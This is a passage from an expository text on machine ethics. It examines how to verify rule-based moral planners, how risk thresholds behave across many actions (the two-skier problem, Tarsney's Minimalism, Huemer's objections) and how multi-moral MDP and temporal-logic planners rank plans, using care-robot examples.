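Verification has to cover plans that the system has not yet met. Suppose a program chooses among three plans, and each plan may break any of four principles. Each plan then has 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns of breaches, and the three together have 16³ = 4,096. A computer can easily check them all, and the researchers who built the aircraft system Ethan ran a check of this kind. A fifth principle raises the number to 32,768, and 20 principles raise it to about 1.2 × 10¹⁸.

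If the order of the plans makes no difference, the verifier can treat rearrangements of the same plans as one case. This reduces 4,096 cases to 816, but still leaves about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ for 20 principles. A general proof scales better. If the designer can prove that the program compares any two lists of breaches correctly and always keeps the better plan, the result holds for any number of principles.

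### When few rules apply at once

Defenders of large rule sets can reply that only a few rules matter in any one situation, which is a good reply when it comes to checking a plan. If five of a system's 200 rules apply at each step and the system can look them up directly, a 50-step plan needs 250 tests instead of 10,000. Zhong and colleagues keep the list short by writing rules for one planning problem at a time, since what a principle such as beneficence requires depends heavily on the context. The user then has to review a new set of rules for each problem.

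To look up the relevant rules, the robot must also recognise its situation. A rule about other people's property applies to a key card only if the card belongs to someone else, and the robot may not know whose it is. Stenseke's point about stored knowledge applies here too.

The reply is weaker for listing and verification, because the designer doesn't know in advance which five rules will apply together. Two hundred rules can form about 2.5 billion groups of five. If no more than two rules ever applied at once, a team could review all 19,900 pairs with the help of software. Even then, a plan can bring together rules that never apply at the same moment, as it did for Neufeld's self-driving car on the one-way street.

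Whole-plan principles remain hard to check even with few rules, because the work comes from the many ways of combining actions. Lindner and colleagues' proof for do-no-harm uses a single harmful fact, and their proof for the utilitarian principle uses only two valuable ones. Stenseke notes that exponential growth matters little when the input is sure to stay small, and that in many hard problems only one part of the input causes it. Under do-no-harm, that part is the set of actions that could affect the harm. If only eight actions in a 50-step plan could affect whether a resident's insulin spoils, the program has to test 2⁸ = 256 combinations for that harm, instead of about 10¹⁵.

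## Small risks spread over many actions

The examples so far have assumed that the robot can tell whether each action breaks a rule, but often it can only estimate the chance. Suppose the care robot is clearing unlabelled items from a common room, and each item has a 4 per cent chance of belonging to a resident who has not agreed to its removal. A designer who wants to forbid taking property, but still let the robot do its work, might permit any action with a risk of 5 per cent or less. The robot could then remove every item. But if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of n items belongs to such a resident is 1 − 0.96ⁿ.

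| Items removed | Highest risk of any one action | Chance of at least one breach | Expected number of breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 0.04 |
| 2 | 4% | 7.84% | 0.08 |
| 20 | 4% | 55.8% | 0.8 |
| 100 | 4% | 98.3% | 4 |

The designer has to decide whether the limit applies to each action or to the whole bundle. If it applies to each action, the robot may remove all hundred items, although it will almost certainly take something that belongs to a resident. If it applies to the bundle, the robot may remove one item but not two.

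### The two skiers

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised this problem for absolute prohibitions, which hold whatever the consequences. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extended it to every theory on which some reasons outweigh any amount of others, which covers strict rankings as well as vetoes. Such a theory would permit almost nothing if it forbade every action with some chance of breaking the grave rule, since almost any action might, for example, break a promise the agent has forgotten. If it forbade only actions that are certain to break the rule, the rule would hardly ever apply. The remaining option is to forbid actions whose chance of breaking the rule exceeds some limit between 0 and 100 per cent.

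Jackson and Smith's example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* presents it, shows what is wrong with a limit. Two skiers are coming down a mountain on different paths. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier responsible. Your moral theory tells you to kill deliberate attackers in defence of others, but absolutely forbids killing someone who is a threat by accident. You don't know whether the skiers realise what they are doing. Each has a probability p of being innocent, independently of the other, so the chance that at least one is innocent is

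1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p².

Suppose each shot has a 4 per cent chance of killing an innocent person, and the limit is 5 per cent. You may shoot either skier, but not both, because shooting both raises the chance of killing an innocent person to 7.84 per cent. Judging each shot separately avoids this conflict by permitting both shots. But if you could hit both skiers with one bullet, that single action would have a risk of 7.84 per cent and would be forbidden. It seems absurd that you may kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one.

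The limit conflicts with Huemer's principle "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If you may do A whether or not you do B, and may do B whether or not you do A, then you may do both. The "whether or not" clauses are needed because some acts interfere with each other. In Huemer's example, a bomb disposal officer can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but cutting both sets it off. She may cut the red wire only if she leaves the blue one alone, so the case is not a counterexample. Shooting one skier, by contrast, has no effect on whether the other is innocent.

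### Ways of keeping the limit

One response is to apply the limit to the whole series and deny that the acts are morally independent. Shooting the first skier uses up most of the permitted risk, so you may not then shoot the second. Huemer replies with the example of criminal trials. Suppose the limit for punishing an innocent person is 5 per cent, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is at most a thousandth of that, 0.005 per cent. If every convicted defendant has exactly that chance of being innocent, the 1,026th conviction takes the risk of the whole series over the limit, and the courts must stop convicting.

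It is also unclear whose acts belong to the series. If the limit covers everybody's acts, today's jury needs stronger evidence because of what other juries did yesterday. If it covers only one person's acts, two members of the same jury may need different standards of proof because one has served before. Similarly, a robot that had removed one item with a 4 per cent risk could accept a further risk of only about 1.04 per cent, so it would have to leave the next item for a second robot that had not yet used its allowance. The designer could reset the allowance every day or after every job, but that choice would be as conventional as the choice of a unit for counting breaches.

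Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, by contrast applies the limit only to single choices. On this view, which he calls Minimalism, a series of permissible choices is itself permissible, whatever its total risk. He argues that a theory with absolute prohibitions forbids breaking a rule now even to prevent yourself from breaking it five times later, so it doesn't need a score for the whole series. Neufeld's merchant made this kind of trade when it entered one dangerous area to avoid two others. Tarsney argues that killing both skiers with one bullet still involves two choices if you could also have shot either one alone. If the only options are to kill both or neither, killing both is one choice with a risk of 7.84 per cent, and it is forbidden. He accepts that this is very counterintuitive.

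When a program applies Minimalism, its verdict depends on how the designer has divided the plan into actions. The program would permit each of twenty separate removals but forbid a single action called "clear the room", which would have a risk of 55.8 per cent.

Tarsney also gives a step-by-step argument against absolute prohibitions. Suppose someone may take a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others. Then a thousand people may each do so separately, although the chance that at least one innocent person dies is about 99.996 per cent. If a thousand people may do this, then one person may do it a thousand times over her lifetime. If she may do that, she may also take the thousand risks all at once, then by pressing one button, and then as a single choice. It should make no difference if the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people are certain to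 die, or if she learns their names. She would then be killing ten known innocent people to save 10,000, which the prohibition was supposed to rule out. Tarsney thinks the least implausible step to reject is the one from a thousand choices to a single choice.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend a limit based on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to his own 4 per cent risk of being wrongly killed, but not to the other skier's, so you may shoot both. In the common room, the limit would allow all twenty actions if each item had a different possible owner, but not if the items might all belong to the same resident and the risks were independent, because she would then have a 55.8 per cent chance of losing something. The original problem therefore returns whenever several actions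 put the same person at risk.

Huemer's main objection is that a limit for each person can favour options that are certain to harm many people. He imagines a soldier who can end a war, and so save far more lives than he takes, in any of these ways:

- shooting one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian;
- bombing a building that holds 500 people, with a 10 per cent chance that they are all innocent civilians;
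- destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants.

If the rule limits each person's risk of being killed to 10 per cent, it forbids only shooting the one man. It permits destroying a city because each inhabitant has just a 10 per cent chance of being killed, even though a million innocent people are certain to die.

Any limit also looks arbitrary, an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to *The Implementation Problem for Deontology* (Jackson and Smith 2016), among others. Tarsney tries to derive one. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint her house, but would rather go to a match. Keeping a promise is better than any outing, and breaking one is worse than any dull afternoon. If the chance that you promised is at least 50 per cent, helping your friend is at least as likely as going to the match to reach any given level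 of value, and more likely to reach some levels, so going would be irrational. Below 50 per cent, the argument no longer works. Tarsney recognises that 50 per cent is far too high for grave rules, such as the rule against punishing the innocent, so his argument gives only the highest limit a designer could defend.

### Weighing risks instead

Huemer would give up infinite weights. If an act that is certain to break a rule has a finite weight W, an act with probability p of breaking it has the weight p × W. With the care robot's moral cost of 5 for taking property and a probability of 0.04 per item, each item adds 0.04 × 5 = 0.2, and twenty items add 4. This method sets no limit that a series of acts could cross. The usual objection to addition is that enough small benefits can justify a grave breach.

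The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a compromise in which the benefits have a ceiling. Suppose saving lives is worth at most 100, however many people are saved, and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. An act that is certain to kill an innocent person is then never justified, but an act with a risk of up to 10 per cent can be. However, if all the benefits in a series of acts count towards the same ceiling, the ceiling also limits the total risk of the series. One act with a 4 per cent risk has an expected harm of 40 and might be justified, but three such acts have an expected harm of 120, which no number of saved lives could outweigh.

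Strict rankings become more extreme under uncertainty. If the program compares the expected number of takings first, it will choose three hundred certain deceptions over a one-in-a-million chance of taking a key card. Estimated probabilities, like graded scores, hardly ever tie exactly, so the lower-ranked rules would almost never affect the choice. The designer could treat very small probabilities as zero, but would then need another limit.

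Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, thinks that defenders of moral rules should not multiply probabilities by values. In his view, rules apply to intentional acts, and a change in risk can change which act a person is performing. He imagines a driver who could take a short cut across farmland where children often play, and would not see them from his truck. Driving there is wrong even if the truck carries food to a famine. During the harvest, when the children are strictly kept away, the driver may be required to take the same route.

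A designer could follow this approach by writing a rule against driving where children are likely to be playing. Whether the truck complied would then not depend on whether anybody was hurt. But the designer would still have to specify how likely is too likely, and a hundred trips could each comply with the rule and still be dangerous when taken together.

### Expected sums and expected maximums

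Multiplying by probabilities works well with addition because the expected sum of the costs is the sum of the expected costs:

E[c₁ + … + cₙ] = E[c₁] + … + E[cₙ].

Expected costs add up this way even when the risks are linked. Twenty items have an expected cost of 20 × 0.2 = 4 whether they belong to different people or all came from one resident's bag.

The expected maximum does depend on how the risks are linked. Suppose each of the twenty items has a 4 per cent chance of belonging to a resident who has not agreed. If the items either all belong to such a resident or are all free to take, the chance of at least one breach is 4 per cent, and the expected maximum is 0.04 × 5 = 0.2. If the risks are independent, the expected maximum is about 2.79. If at most one item can belong to such a resident, the chance of a breach is 80 per cent and the expected maximum is 4. A program given only the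 separate risks therefore cannot calculate the expected maximum.

Even when the risks are independent, the robot may need to remember what it has already done. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance at the first step of meeting a visitor it must deceive, at a cost of 2. Otherwise the step costs nothing. At the second step, it can deceive a porter, which certainly costs 2, or use an unlabelled key card, which has a 30 per cent chance of counting as a taking, in which case it costs 5.

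| Second step | Expected cost of this step | Expected maximum if the robot has deceived nobody | Expected maximum if it has deceived the visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceive the porter | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Use the card | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.9 |

Under addition, the robot should use the card in both situations, because 1.5 is less than 2. Under the expected maximum, it should use the card only if it has deceived nobody. If it has already deceived the visitor, a second deception leaves the maximum unchanged, while the card might raise it. A robot that remembers the first step has an expected maximum of (1.5 + 2) / 2 = 1.75. A robot that doesn't remember must make the same choice in both situations, and its lowest possible expected maximum is 2, which it gets by always deceiving the porter.

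The recursion for the maximum, which worked when outcomes were certain, therefore needs an extra variable. Let m be the worst cost so far, and let c be the cost that the next action turns out to have:

W(s, m) = min over a of E[W(s′, max(m, c))], with W = m at the goal.

The care robot has only three possible values of m (0, 2 and 5), so the number of states at most triples. With finely graded costs, the number of states could grow much more.

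### Planning under several moral theories

Kolker and colleagues judge uncertain plans in a different way that needs no fixed risk limit. Their model, the multi-moral Markov decision process, has the usual states, actions and transition probabilities, a starting state and a fixed number of steps. It adds a set of moral theories, ranked with ties allowed. Each theory draws on a moral consideration, such as utility or whether anyone has broken the law, and each consideration has its own method of combining moral worth with probabilities.

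The planner works backwards, so Kolker and colleagues have to assume that moral worth is additive, by which they mean that a better step followed by a better continuation must produce a better whole. Expected utility satisfies this assumption, but the expected maximum violates it if the planner stores only one number for each state. In the example above, using the card is the better continuation on its own (1.5 against 2), but it makes the whole plan worse after a deception (2.9 against 2). Kolker and colleagues suggest that a theory could keep all the information about states and probabilities instead of one expected value, although the data would grow exponentially.

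The planner first finds the undominated policies and then compares them by hypothetical retrospection, a procedure devised by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. This means imagining looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes and asking whether the decision was right given what the agent knew at the time. Suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. The company may later have reason to regret making the beauty product, because it missed the chance to save lives. It has no such reason to regret researching the drug, even if the research fails, because the risk was worth taking.

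The program treats every possible outcome of a policy as an argument for that policy. An outcome of a rival policy defeats this argument under a given theory if the rival outcome is better and the rival policy also had the better expectation. A policy's non-acceptability is the total probability of its defeated outcomes, counting each outcome once for every theory under which it is defeated. The planner chooses the policy with the lowest non-acceptability.

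In the simple insulin case, Hal can either steal at once or wait throughout. If only utility counts, stealing has the higher expected utility (−5 against −8.4), so no outcome of stealing is defeated, even one in which Hal and Carla both die. Waiting is defeated whenever Hal dies, which has a probability of 0.84. If a ban on stealing ranks equally with utility, it defeats every outcome in which Hal steals. The non-acceptability of stealing then rises to 1, and Hal should wait.

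Kolker and colleagues tested their planner on a longer version. Hal's supply arrives in 200 minutes, and without insulin he has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each ten-minute step. If he goes to Carla's house, he has a 20 per cent chance of being caught. After a theft, Carla has a 10 per cent chance of dying in each step. Hal can also leave money, and a large sum has a 70 per cent chance of covering the cost of the insulin.

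| Theories and their ranking | Hal's policy | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's life and Carla's life equal | steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's life first | wait | 0 |
| Hal's life first | steal | 0 |
| Both lives and a ban on stealing, all equal | steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's life and a ban on stealing without compensation equal, Carla's life below them | steal and leave the large sum | 0.147 |

When the two lives rank equally, Kolker and colleagues say that stealing matches intuition because Hal is in greater danger. A plain sum also favours stealing, but only narrowly, with expected utilities of about −10.03 for stealing and −10.21 for waiting. They also report that allowing compensation partly reduces the non-acceptability. The last two rows don't isolate this effect, because the ranking of Carla's life also changes. When there was no rule about stealing, that change alone reduced non-acceptability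 from 0.109 to 0.

Hypothetical retrospection judges a plan's actions together rather than separately. If the care robot could leave the twenty items where they were, a rule against taking other people's property would defeat every outcome in which at least one item turned out to be somebody's. Taking all twenty would then have a non-acceptability of 0.558, compared with 0.04 for a single item. Tiny risks therefore count for little unless the rule they might break ranks above the reasons for taking them. The method can take a lot of computation, because the number of possible outcomes can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Kolker and colleagues recommend it for small problems that need careful ethical scrutiny.

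### The worst outcome and the worst action

A robot may have no probabilities to work with, particularly when the result depends on what other people decide. *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, by Grandi, Lorini and Parker, covers this case using ranked values in temporal logic, as in the earlier work on the hospital robot. It assumes that every combination of actions has one definite result, but that an agent knows only its own plan and not the plans of the others. The agent can compare its plans pessimistically, by their worst possible outcomes, or optimistically, by their best.

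Pessimistic comparison, which uses a plan's worst possible outcome, is easily confused with worst-case aggregation, which uses its worst action. A robot that leaves a door open may break no rule, so its worst action has a moral cost of 0, but in the worst outcome a confused resident wanders into the road. If a robot lies to a porter about the time, its worst action has a moral cost of 2, though the lie may cause no harm.

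A designer can combine the two ideas by choosing the plan whose worst action is least bad in the worst outcome. This is easier to compute than the expected maximum, because the planner takes a maximum over both outcomes and actions, so it doesn't need to track the worst moral cost so far. In the example with the porter and the key card, the robot compares 2 with 5 and deceives the porter, whatever happened at the first step. But it would make the same choice if the card had only a one-in-a-million chance of belonging to somebody else, so the robot again tolerates no risk.

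Pessimistic comparison can also rank all plans equally. Grandi and colleagues describe a childcare robot, Rob, that shares toys between two children, Adam and Beth. Its values, in order, are that each child has at least one toy, that nobody takes a toy from anyone else, and that the children have equal numbers of toys. If two agents try to move a toy from the same holder at once, it stays where it is. When Rob holds all the toys at the start, every plan has an equally bad worst outcome, because Adam might block all of Rob's moves while Beth breaks as many of the values as possible. Optimistic comparison does better here because any plan in which Rob takes a toy from a child breaks the second value even in its best outcome.

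Optimistic comparison fails in a different example, where several agents want someone to empty a bin. If one agent does nothing, another may still empty the bin, so the best outcome of doing nothing is as good as the best outcome of emptying it.

Grandi and colleagues therefore add two tests of responsibility. An agent is actively blameworthy for breaking a value if its plan guarantees an avoidable violation, whatever the others do. It is passively blameworthy if the others' choices could lead to a violation that it could have prevented by acting differently. Rob is blameworthy in both senses if it plans to take a toy. An agent that leaves the bin for others is passively blameworthy, because they might leave it too. Grandi and colleagues do not turn these tests into a full ranking of plans. They prove that checking either test is PSPACE-complete.

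Neither test accounts for how likely a violation is. If the care robot leaves a medicine cupboard unlocked, it is passively blameworthy for any harm that locking the cupboard would have prevented, whether residents try the door every day or almost never.
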